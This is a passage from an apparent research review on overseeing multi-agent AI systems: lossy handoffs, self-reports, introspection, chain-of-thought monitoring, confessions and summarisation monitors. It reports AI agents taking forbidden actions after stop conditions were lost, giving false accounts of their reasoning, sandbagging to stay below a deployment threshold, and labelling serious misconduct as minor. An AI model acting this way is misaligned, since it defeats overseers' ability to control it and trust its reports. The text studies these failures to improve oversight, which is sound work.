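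The 97.2% deactivation figure after repeated compression includes handoffs that dropped the prerequisite entirely and handoffs that kept it but lost the stop condition. The prerequisite was missing from 73.6% of handoffs, so at least 23.6% still stated it without the stop condition. A test that searched the handoffs for the missing approval would have passed that 23.6%.

The experiment was designed to put stop conditions under pressure, so its percentages don't estimate how often this happens in an ordinary office. The repeated compression was also simulated, because one model call wrote the whole chain of stages. In a smaller comparison with 48 episodes per condition, a light summary deactivated 25% of stop conditions and led to no forbidden actions. A handoff with two simulated steps, which Sun and colleagues call normal, deactivated all of them and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of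 episodes. These procedures differed in format and framing as well as length, so compression alone may not explain the difference in results.

The models also differed widely in how often they took forbidden actions. Across all conditions, including those that passed the stop condition on directly, GPT-5.4-mini never took one, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 58.3% of episodes with reasoning and 43.1% without. In a smaller panel of other models, GPT-5.4 took forbidden actions in 17.6% of episodes with reasoning and in none without. Longer reasoning therefore does not reliably prevent forbidden actions, at least for these models.

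The measurement seems sound. Five models judged 240 handoffs with no information about how the writer had produced them. The majority judged the stop condition deactivated in 1.6% of the handoffs from experimental conditions meant to preserve it and in 90.5% of the rest. The models agreed much less with the original scoring on whether a handoff named the owner, so the results for that field are less reliable.

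### Repairing the report and checking the action

Sun and colleagues then ran 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, with two executors each, giving 128 runs. Executors recognised the stop condition in 6.2% of the runs and took a forbidden action in 85.2%. After Sun and colleagues restored all four fields, executors recognised the stop condition in 99.2% of runs and took no forbidden actions.

A separate test, with 64 new handoffs for each repair, restored the fields one at a time:

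| Field restored | Forbidden action |
|---|---:|
| None | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite only | 73.4% |
| Owner only | 21.9% |
| Fallback only | 10.9% |
| Status only | 0.0% |
| All four | 0.0% |

The second row is the clearest evidence that a warning can reach an executor without constraining what it does. Every handoff in that row stated the missing prerequisite, yet executors still took the forbidden action almost three-quarters of the time. A label stating that the action was blocked prevented all of these violations.

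However, the executor's instructions explain part of this. The executor was instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative, to choose a safe alternative if the handoff contained an explicit stop or a duty to check approval, and not to let caveats block an action. These instructions required it to obey the status label. An executor instructed to stop whenever an approval is missing would presumably make better use of the prerequisite alone. Restoring the fallback could also change the action that the handoff recommended, so the low rate in that row isn't due only to the extra information.

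The label isn't essential either. When Sun and colleagues restored everything except the label in the original 64 handoffs, executors recognised the stop condition in only 40.6% of runs but took the forbidden action in 7.0%. It probably helped that the repaired handoffs still specified the forbidden action.

The executor can also be made safer without repairing the handoffs. Sun and colleagues kept the same handoffs and told executors to check for visible authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. A stricter instruction, a permission lookup and an instruction to request human approval each reduced them to zero. But 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged.

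A supervisor that judged those handoffs by their results would see two bad actions in 128 runs and might reasonably conclude that its agents were reporting well. The damage would matter when another reader relied on the same handoff, such as an auditor, a planner or an executor without the check. Sun and colleagues didn't test a second reader, so how much harm would follow is unknown.

The check may not be enough even for the first reader. In the payments case, each part of a split bill would pass it. The stop condition has to refer to the original bill, and the report has to keep the information that connects the payments to that bill.

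### What gets lost on the way down

In these experiments, a reviewer passed a finding to the agent that had to act on it. This is more like a supervisor instructing a sub-policy than a sub-policy reporting back, and other studies have found that information is lost when instructions are passed down.

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build working AI agents for simulated businesses. In their own set-up, an orchestrator learned the requirements, and a coding subagent received only what the orchestrator wrote to it. The orchestrator had the exact name of the field that would contain the documents, "file_data". In one build, for an agent that reviews contracts, it told the subagent that the document text "is whatever is in the input". The subagent guessed at other field names, so the finished agent never received the contracts. It still scored 0.37 out of 1.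 An otherwise similar build, in which the orchestrator told the subagent to decode the "file data", scored 0.50.

This loss affected 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9%, and 24 of the 29 were for contract review, where the task specification had no separate section on the input format. Contract-review builds with the loss averaged 0.18, against 0.44 for the others. The count is a lower bound on lost context because Srivastava and colleagues searched only for details with exact names and couldn't measure the loss of things like business rules. The strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never lost the field name, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in 4 of the 18 builds where it mattered. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the subagent the specification as a file so the orchestrator doesn't have to paraphrase it.

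Passing on a field name is simpler than judging what each subagent needs. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgement in 33 models. Each model received a list of facts and had to divide them among several subagents, giving each exactly what its job required. On average, the models got the whole division right 17.2% of the time, a harsh measure because one misplaced fact counted as failure. But they also omitted shared background for 12% to 45% of the roles that needed it, depending on the team's layout and the role. In most layouts, they omitted it more often for reviewers than for the agents doing the work. A reviewer without the background may not know that a stop condition applies. The benchmark scored only the instructions, so it doesn't show how often the subagents would have failed or asked for what was missing.

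In deployed systems, an omission can waste a lot of work even when the subagent eventually recovers. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) studied 147 recorded incidents on one company's platform for writing software with agents. In one incident, the repair instructions pointed only to files that the agents weren't allowed to change. The platform had already identified the cause of the failure but discarded that information. The agents made 943 tool calls in 71 minutes, and 451 of these were spent reading and searching for the cause again. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, also lists delegation without the necessary information as a recurring failure, for example when an agent hands over the job of publishing an article without the article's text.

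An orchestrator can also add false information. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked models for the release years of books, some of them published after the models' training data ended. For the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent correctly answered 2015 for the song, so nothing in the answer reveals the orchestrator's mistake. An orchestrator that made this mistake would need to see some of the evidence, such as the singer's name, to notice it.

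### What never comes back up

The rest of Stojanovska and colleagues' study is about the opposite direction, from the lower layer to the upper one. They compared a single agent that searched the web itself with an orchestrator that could only delegate searches to subagents. Both used the same model. The orchestrator received each subagent's final answer but none of its search history. In one case, the orchestrator told a subagent to get a country's growth figures from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked for the same reason.

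When a website refused to open a page, single agents still answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% for orchestrators that had to delegate everything and 52% for those that could choose whether to delegate. Some of this gap must have other causes, because delegation also did worse overall on recent facts, by 9 to 11 percentage points, and because refusals may have affected harder items in one set-up than in another. Misdirected questions like the one about the song also contribute. The comparison is consistent with the idea that unreported failures are hard to recover from, but it doesn't separate their effect from these other causes.

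Stojanovska and colleagues tested the idea more directly by telling subagents to report the addresses of any pages they couldn't open. On questions about recent growth figures, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.51 when delegation was optional and from 0.35 to 0.44 when it was compulsory. A single GPT-5 agent scored 0.89. The accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.70 to 0.62 with optional delegation and from 0.73 to 0.64 with compulsory delegation. With only 30 questions in each condition, changes of this size could be due to chance.

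So reporting the failure helped little, if at all. That may be because the orchestrator still couldn't open a page itself and could only send another subagent, which had no memory of the earlier attempts. A report that a source is closed is useful when the supervisor directs the next subagent to another source. The typists in Pinet and Nozari's experiments had a similar problem, since they noticed most of their errors on a blank screen but rarely corrected them.

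Some failures produce no error to report. Shaikh and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes. The platform had several safeguards that watched for errors, but none could react because every call succeeded. The agent stopped only because a person noticed and ended the run. A summary stating "54 calls, no errors" would have been correct, but it would not have shown that the agent was repeating the same call.

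The platform also decided whether a repair was stuck by comparing the problems the agent reported after each attempt. But for one class of failures, the report contained only the name of the failed check, which was the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none, so the platform declared every such repair stuck on the third round. In one run, all six components had been finished, but the run ended with three. This is the lookalike problem from control theory in a working system, because the supervisor couldn't distinguish a repair that was nearly done from one that was making no progress.

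These incidents come from a single platform, and the team that built it also diagnosed them. In most cases, though, the record includes a test in which undoing the fix brought the failure back, so the diagnoses are fairly secure. We don't know how common such failures are on other platforms.

The evidence is better for handoffs down to the executor than for reports going up. Sun and colleagues compared damaged and intact handoffs for the same tasks, then repaired the damage and saw the executor's behaviour change. Srivastava and colleagues searched the code for a word and found it missing. The evidence on reports going up consists of a comparison whose result has several possible causes, one inconclusive attempt at a remedy and a set of incidents. None of these studies gave a subagent a stop condition to discover and then measured whether its report to the orchestrator kept the condition's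 force. This gap matters because a supervisor that reads summaries depends mainly on the reports it receives. The mechanism probably works in that direction too, since in both cases a model rewrites a finding for a reader who can't check it, but the 76.7% and 97.2% figures should not be applied to reports going up.

### When the warning does arrive

A supervisor can receive a good report and fail to use it. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of models debate questions over several rounds. They then used other models to classify the faults in 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer, and a debate could have several faults.

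| Fault | Failed debates | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any failure of the moderator or hierarchy | 1,379 | 42.9% |
| Weak oversight or poor questions between rounds | 348 | 10.8% |
| Wrong final choice or combination of answers | 219 | 6.8% |
| Useful correction, test result or warning ignored | 494 | 15.4% |
| Evidence or tool result ignored or not shared | 300 | 9.3% |

The 42.9% figure is a poor measure of bad supervision because in the largest group it includes, 856 debates, the agents kept drifting or changing direction. The second and third rows are closer to what a supervisor does. Even there, most of the debates had a moderator that had no chance to ask questions and only picked an answer at the end if the agents couldn't agree. The agents were also mostly small open models, and a debate is quite different from a supervisor delegating work.

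Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that ended correctly. Moderator or hierarchy failures appeared in 12.0% of them, compared with 42.5% of failed debates on the same kinds of question. Some of that difference may come from the labelling, since the models that labelled failed debates were told that something had gone wrong, while those that labelled successful debates weren't told the outcome. Adding an active supervisor made the agents switch answers less often but didn't significantly reduce the number of wrong results.

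Supervisors can also reject or recheck correct reports. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiments, a subagent correctly reported that a book had come out in 2016, but the date in the orchestrator's memory was 2022, and it output "Subagent is wrong". The orchestrator rejected at most 0.3% of correct answers outright. More often it sent the same task out again, as it did for 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% about recent ones. Rechecking is sensible if a supervisor has no evidence for an answer, but it requires another search, and the second answer also comes without its evidence.

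A stop condition that stays in force can also do harm. On the platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied, automatic checks blocked correct work in twelve incidents. One check rejected a standard, documented way of writing code sixteen times across four services. In the most wasteful incident, the platform had misdiagnosed a fault and confined the agent to the wrong files. The agent went 107 turns without an accepted change because it wasn't allowed to read the file that contained the fault.

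The owner and fallback fields matter more than the repair experiments suggest. In those experiments, the status label alone prevented every forbidden action, but all the stop conditions were correct. An agent that meets a mistaken stop condition also needs the owner field, which names who can lift the condition, and the fallback field, which gives what the agent can do in the meantime. Without them, the agent will keep trying until its budget runs out.

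## Can a sub-policy give a true account of itself?

Without a separate checker, the payments supervisor depends on a *self-report*, the sub-policy's own account of what it did and how it works. Suppose the supervisor asks why three suppliers each received four payments, and the sub-policy answers "to simplify the bookkeeping". The answer could be false because the sub-policy has no access to the computation that made it split the bills, or because training rewarded answers that supervisors like. The real cause could also be a combination of many small influences that the supervisor has no words for, and then any short answer would be partly wrong.

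These causes need different remedies, because rewarding honesty can't supply information that the sub-policy lacks, and better access doesn't help if training rewards a favourable story. The supervisor's question also matters. The sub-policy can answer "How many bills did you receive?" by rereading its record, provided compaction hasn't removed the answer. It can't answer "Why did you split them?" that way, because the record doesn't contain the procedure behind its actions.

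### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model that added two numbers correctly but gave a false account of how it had done so. Researchers traced the components active inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum as near 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a 6 and a 9 give a 5. The model combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

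Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. If so, its explanation resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who reported whatever fitted a general theory. The model had no evident incentive to give the schoolbook explanation instead of the true one.

The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for a short prompt, but the last-digit path seems to be real. In another task that relied on it, the researchers swapped it for the path that handles two 9s, and the last digit of the answer changed from 5 to 8, as it should.

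A false account like this would mislead anyone looking for faults. A user who believed it would check for forgotten carries, but the actual method might fail when the rough estimate is too far off.

### Planted concepts

Tracing a computation takes hours of human work, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Researchers can test self-reports more quickly by changing something inside the model and asking the model about it, because they then know the right answer.

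In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, as it read a request about a word such as "bread". Subtracting the model's average activations for other words left a pattern that represented the word's concept. In a different conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one, while adding this pattern to its activations.

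Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and it reported nothing in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. Lindsey still calls the ability highly unreliable. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. A supervisor would usually have to ask a similarly general question, because it doesn't know what to ask about.

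Others have since repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts on two of the largest such models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, detects an injection.

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
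|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | at least 20% | about 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The open models detected injections far more often than they identified them. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and in 74.8% of those cases it said "apple". If Qwen could partly read the injected concept, its wrong guesses should be related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd without detecting what, and then make up the rest. They found little sign that injections bias the models towards "yes" in general, but did find such a bias when a question was framed like the one about injected thoughts. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of its answers that it felt as though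 it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same setting, so the bias doesn't fully explain those reports.

The last two rows of the table suggest that Gemma can detect more than it normally reports. Suppressing the internal pattern that drives refusals raised detection about sixfold, probably because training had taught the model to deny having internal states. But training Gemma as an assistant also helped. Before that, it reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were. Prompts also have inconsistent effects. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama 70B a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while a similar document helped a Qwen model.

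Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned what the models are detecting. They added trials that left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When Singh and colleagues offered manipulation of the prompt as a separate answer, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish it from manipulation of their activations. Their reports are therefore consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude only that this test doesn't show that the models can introspect, not that they can't.

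Like the conflict alarm described earlier, this sensitivity could be useful but would miss the split bills, because the sub-policy splits bills habitually.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the most negative result so far. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. The measure was the chance that an altered run received a higher detection score than an unaltered one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007. The information was present in the activations, however, because a simple classifier that read them recognised altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model that Ferrara trained for the task judged all 200 test trials correctly.

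One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence in that answer fell after an alteration. This is a little like how the typists' fingers slowed after errors they didn't notice. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar gap with an injected pain state. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the model could learn to name it without error, but with almost every way of asking, it reported the state no more often than in control trials.

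Ferrara's models may have been too small, with at most 15 billion parameters compared with 27 billion or more for the open models in the table. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier ones, but it shows that a model can contain the information a supervisor needs and still not report it when asked.

### Information that only the sub-policy has

A self-report is most valuable if it rests on *privileged access*, meaning the system can learn something about itself that an outside observer with the same text can't. The evidence on whether language models have such access is mixed.

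The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a related finding that a model needs much less data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model.

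However, a model's statements about which sentences are grammatical match its own internal probabilities no better than other models' statements do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses another failure, this time when models estimated their *temperature*, the setting that controls how random their output is. After writing a "crazy" sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting was, and a different model could guess the temperature equally well from the same text.

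In the experiment closest to the payments case, which Singh and colleagues describe, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from general knowledge. They may have stored the weights as facts during training instead of observing their own computation, but a payments sub-policy that could report how heavily it weighs speed against signatures would be useful to a supervisor either way.

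Privileged access also matters less when the supervisor sees only a summary. The number of bills received is in the record, so an outside monitor could report it just as well as the sub-policy. But a supervisor that hasn't read the record still learns something new from the sub-policy's report. Privileged access becomes important when a company has to choose between asking the sub-policy and giving the record to someone else.

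### Causes with no short description

Even a sub-policy with full access to its workings and no reason to lie might be unable to give a true answer that the supervisor can use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a conventional program can display the rule it followed. But a language model's computation is highly nonlinear, so the effect of one influence depends on many others.

Suppose the sub-policy's tendency to split a bill depends on a combination of the amount, the supplier, the date, how long the last signature took and hundreds of other details. A short account, such as "I split bills when signatures are slow", might be right in 80% of cases. A complete account would consist of thousands of numbers, and the supervisor couldn't tell from them what to change. Asking the sub-policy to be more honest wouldn't make the short account more accurate or the complete one more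 useful.

Even researchers with full access to a model can fail to find a short explanation of its behavior. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined how an appeal to authority affects models' answers to factual questions. A monitor could correctly tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internals didn't isolate a compact cause. One may still exist, but until someone finds it, a supervisor can know that something influenced an answer without being able to get a short explanation of how.

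The supervisor may therefore do better to ask for predictions. The question "What would you do with a $30,000 bill if the manager signed within an hour?" has a short answer however complicated the mechanism is, and the company can test that answer.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is also a self-report, but the model produces it during the work, and the answer may depend on it. Ericsson and Simon found that people report their thoughts better while doing a task than afterwards.

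Anthropic's tracing found both true and false written reasoning in the same family of models. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's internal steps matched its written ones. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the hinted result.

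Researchers can also test an account without access to the model's internals. They ask the same question with and without a hint, and if the hint changes the answer, a faithful account should mention the hint. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that in experiments from 2025, including Anthropic's, models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning less than half the time.

More recent work distinguishes two properties that this test treats as one. *Faithfulness* is whether the reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer, and *monitorability* is whether a reader can detect the behaviour of interest from the reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains how researchers measure each.

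To test faithfulness, a second model reads a model's answer and reasoning, then predicts the first model's answer to a slightly different question. Faithful reasoning should improve the prediction. If the payments sub-policy writes that it split a bill because signatures are slow, a reader would predict that it will stop splitting bills when signatures become fast. If it continues, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

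For monitorability, a common score multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor catches by the share of good cases that it leaves alone:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none of the good ones. The version in use also corrects for answers that match a hint but that the model would have given without it.

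Li and colleagues show why a supervisor needs evidence of both properties. With the appeal to authority, monitoring worked although nobody could explain the mechanism. In another case, models looked for security flaws in code. Their internals contained information about the flaws, and this information influenced their answers. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning did no better than always guessing the more common verdict, even when it was given the correct answer.

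Written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to reach an answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) confirmed this in eleven models. If using a hint takes several steps of calculation, the model has to write the steps down, where a monitor can see them. The experiments used only simple hints, and the conclusion depends on the written steps meaning what they appear to mean. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) addresses the harder case, in which the influence isn't an explicit hint that a monitor can look for.

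Bill splitting is the harder case on both counts. The habit comes from training rather than the prompt, and dividing $18,000 by four takes almost no calculation. The sub-policy could easily do it without writing down why.

Outsiders can't easily check how far to trust a particular model's reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report results systematically in its safety framework reports. One outside group has tested 18 leading models with a common method, so those models can be compared.

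### When the reward depends on the report

Economists study self-reports under *principal-agent theory*. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent who knows more about how it was done. If the principal pays according to what the agent reports, the agent gains by reporting good news.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) caution in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the theory assumes an agent with its own interests, whereas an AI agent may instead have acquired dispositions that differ from what the principal wants. But the argument about reports doesn't require interests, because training alone can produce the same result.

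Suppose a sub-policy that has split some bills earns 1 point for reporting that it broke no rules and 0 for admitting that it did. Auditors check a fraction q of the reports, and a false one that they catch costs 9 points. A false report then earns on average

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 9 = 1 − 10q

which is more than an admission earns whenever q is below 10%. If the auditors check 5% of reports, false ones earn half a point on average. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more frequent when they have earned more reward, so false reports become more common. Nothing in the sub-policy has to intend to deceive anyone. It could also earn the point honestly by waiting for signatures, but the company rewards speed as well.

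In 1979, the economist Bengt Holmström showed that a principal should take a signal into account when setting an agent's pay if it reveals something about the agent's conduct that the other measures don't. This is called the *informativeness principle*. A salesperson's pay might reasonably depend on industry-wide demand, even though the salesperson can't influence it, because it helps separate effort from luck. In statistical terms, the principal can ignore a signal only if the existing measures are already a sufficient statistic for conduct.

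The number of bills received passes this test because it reveals splitting that the payment list doesn't show. A self-report passes only if it varies with what the sub-policy did. Rewarding good reports trains the sub-policy to report "no rules broken" every week, whether or not that is true. The supervisor then learns nothing from the report.

Rewarding informative explanations as well doesn't fully solve this, because an agent would still withhold an explanation that lowers the overseer's opinion of its action, as Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. Saunders proposed that the overseer judge the action before reading the explanation, and reward the explanation only for new information. The sub-policy would then lose nothing by explaining its first split bill, but the overseer would recognise the next one and score it badly. This works only if the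 explanation covers a whole class of actions, and the sub-policy may learn a trick long before it can explain it. Saunders offered the idea without an experiment.

### Confessions

OpenAI has tested a simpler way of separating the two rewards. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request and then, when prompted by a system message, writes a *confession*. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and admitting a violation doesn't lower the reward for the answer.

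Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why this should favour the truth even if the model can fool the judge. Let h be the chance that the judge accepts a true admission, and d the chance that it accepts a false denial. The reward for the answer is the same in both cases, so confessing pays whenever

h > d

If a lie succeeds half the time, an admission earns more as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. Admissions should be easy to verify because the model can point to the evidence. Confirming one fault that the model has pointed out is much easier for the judge than searching an answer for every possible fault.

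To test this, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to reward both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to label its sentences with the required counts whether or not the labels were correct, so the judge became worse at assessing the answers. The confessions became more accurate during the same training, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

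Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, not of the violations. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

According to OpenAI, nearly all the misses occurred because the model was confused about the instructions or hadn't noticed its mistake. This is reassuring about the model's incentive to confess, but a sub-policy may still lack the information it needs to do so. If compaction has removed the $5,000 limit from its context, it won't list the limit among its instructions and will honestly report no violation, even if it exceeded the limit.

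The condition h > d also depends on what the judge can check. A judge that never sees the original bills might accept almost every denial, so an admission would have little or no advantage. The separation of rewards could also fail later. If a company used confessions to decide which behaviour to train out of the sub-policy, admissions would again be penalised, though indirectly.

In a follow-up with a somewhat improved version, Barak and colleagues found that training mainly changed what the model wrote after it had misbehaved. After training, it was less likely to say it was unsure and more likely to state that it had failed an objective. Results were worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly, in which the model had read that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

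Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with written reasoning by giving them to a monitor. On many tests the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though on some the confession improved its score. Many of these tests measured the influence of a hint, and being influenced by a hint isn't clearly a violation that a model should confess. Confessions still work when a model writes no reasoning, but because their format is fixed, a model may answer the questions honestly and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

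The model that confesses can draw on the same activations that produced the answer, which could give it information that it never wrote down and that no outside reader has. Barak and colleagues haven't yet tested whether it has this advantage, for example by checking whether a model's confessions are more accurate about its own work than about another model's.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a related method that puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra parameters. These are inactive while the model works, so training the reporter can't change how the main model behaves. The paper also cites an experiment in which models that had learned to admit factual mistakes became more likely to admit hidden objectives, though they hadn't practised doing so.

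### Flagging misconduct without being asked

Confessions are made on request, but Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether models report their own misconduct when reporting is optional. They gave four open models a tool for alerting either an AI monitor or a human reviewer. Each report had to include the type of misconduct, its severity and a quotation as evidence. The tasks tempted the models to follow a planted hint, use a leaked answer or tailor advice to a personal attribute such as age. GPT-5 read each full session and decided which cases warranted a report.

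| Instruction about the tool | Reports as a share of warranted cases |
|---|---:|
| Use it if you judge it necessary | 16% |
| Use it at least once | 87% |
| Your evaluation depends on using it | 147% |

The last figure is above 100% because the models also reported cases that didn't warrant it. Pressure therefore produced more reports without making them much more informative. We would expect this from the principal-agent argument, since the models earned their reward by reporting whether or not there was anything to report.

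Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models never report high-severity misconduct. This seems too strong, because their examples include a case that GPT-5 rated as high and the model reported as low. Across all conditions, the models reported 478 cases that GPT-5 rated as medium or high, and labelled 474 of them low. The supervisor would have received these warnings, but would have missed nearly all of them if it read only those labelled above low. Stop conditions in handoffs were similarly weakened.

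When the models could choose whom to alert, they mostly chose the AI monitor or a junior reviewer and almost never the most senior one. Golchin and Wetter interpret this as a preference for lenient oversight. But the same choice would also make sense for minor problems, and the models had labelled nearly every problem as minor, so their choice adds little evidence about their motives.

Some of the low reporting may also come from disagreement about what counts as misconduct. Adjusting financial advice for a user who is 68 counted as bias, though many advisers would consider it good practice. When models did report bias, they labelled between 21% and 48% of the cases as sycophancy, or undue eagerness to please, so their categories evidently didn't match the supervisor's.

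A reporting rate of 16% makes silence nearly worthless. In the earlier inspection example, 2% of runs were faulty and skipping an inspection made sense only if the risk was below 1.11%. If the sub-policy flags 16% of its faults and never raises a false alarm, the risk after a run with no flag is still

(0.02 × 0.84) / (0.02 × 0.84 + 0.98) ≈ 1.69%

so the supervisor should inspect anyway. The sub-policy would have to flag about 45% of its faults before the supervisor could safely skip an inspection.

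Training may enable a sub-policy to give a true account of itself. Golchin and Wetter cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who trained agents to report their own scheming through a similar tool. This reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did.

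## How well do monitors that read summaries detect misconduct?

A company that doesn't trust the payments sub-policy to summarise its own actions can have another model read the full record and write the summary. This model isn't rewarded for a favourable report. A human reviewer or a *monitor* (a separate model or program that looks for misconduct) can then work from the summary.

### Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation

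Anthropic built such a system for computer use, a feature released in October 2024 that lets its Claude models operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described the system in February 2025 in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. They were concerned about harm that no single interaction reveals. For example, a request to click a button on a website may come from a developer testing the page or from a click farm, which clicks on advertisements to defraud advertisers. An ordinary classifier scores each interaction separately, and the click looks the same in both cases.

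The system works in four steps:

1. A model reads one interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and reduces it to a few hundred tokens. This summary covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the language used.
2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a *usage summary*. This breaks down what the user has been doing, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
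3. The model assigns a tier of harm, using definitions and examples in its prompt.
4. Staff use the tier to decide which cases to review, and open the cited originals to check the model's conclusions.

If a user has 400 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, the full record is 40 million tokens, far too much for a model to read at once. Summaries of 300 tokens each total 120,000 tokens. The first summary of an interaction always comes directly from the original, so no interaction is compressed more than twice, whereas an agent that keeps compacting its context compresses its early history again each time.

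A click farm becomes apparent only in the second step, because one summary that mentions a click on an advertisement is unremarkable, but 300 from the same user are suspicious. Summaries can also reveal harms that nobody listed in advance, because the model is prompted to flag anything overtly harmful. For instance, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list of harms did not explicitly cover.

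Split bills would be harder to find, because the second step can detect four equal invoices from one supplier only if the first step kept the supplier and the amount. A click farm is easier to find because the evidence is the repetition, which shows up even in very short summaries.

Members of Anthropic's own safeguards team compared the interaction summaries with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. The summaries came from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that is now two years old, so current models may well do better.

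These averages could be high even if the summaries of harmful sessions were poor. If 2% of the sampled sessions were harmful and all of those had incomplete summaries, the overall rate could still be 98%. The harmful share was probably higher than in normal use, because the sample included sessions in which staff tested the safeguards. However, the published figures don't separate harmful sessions from harmless ones.

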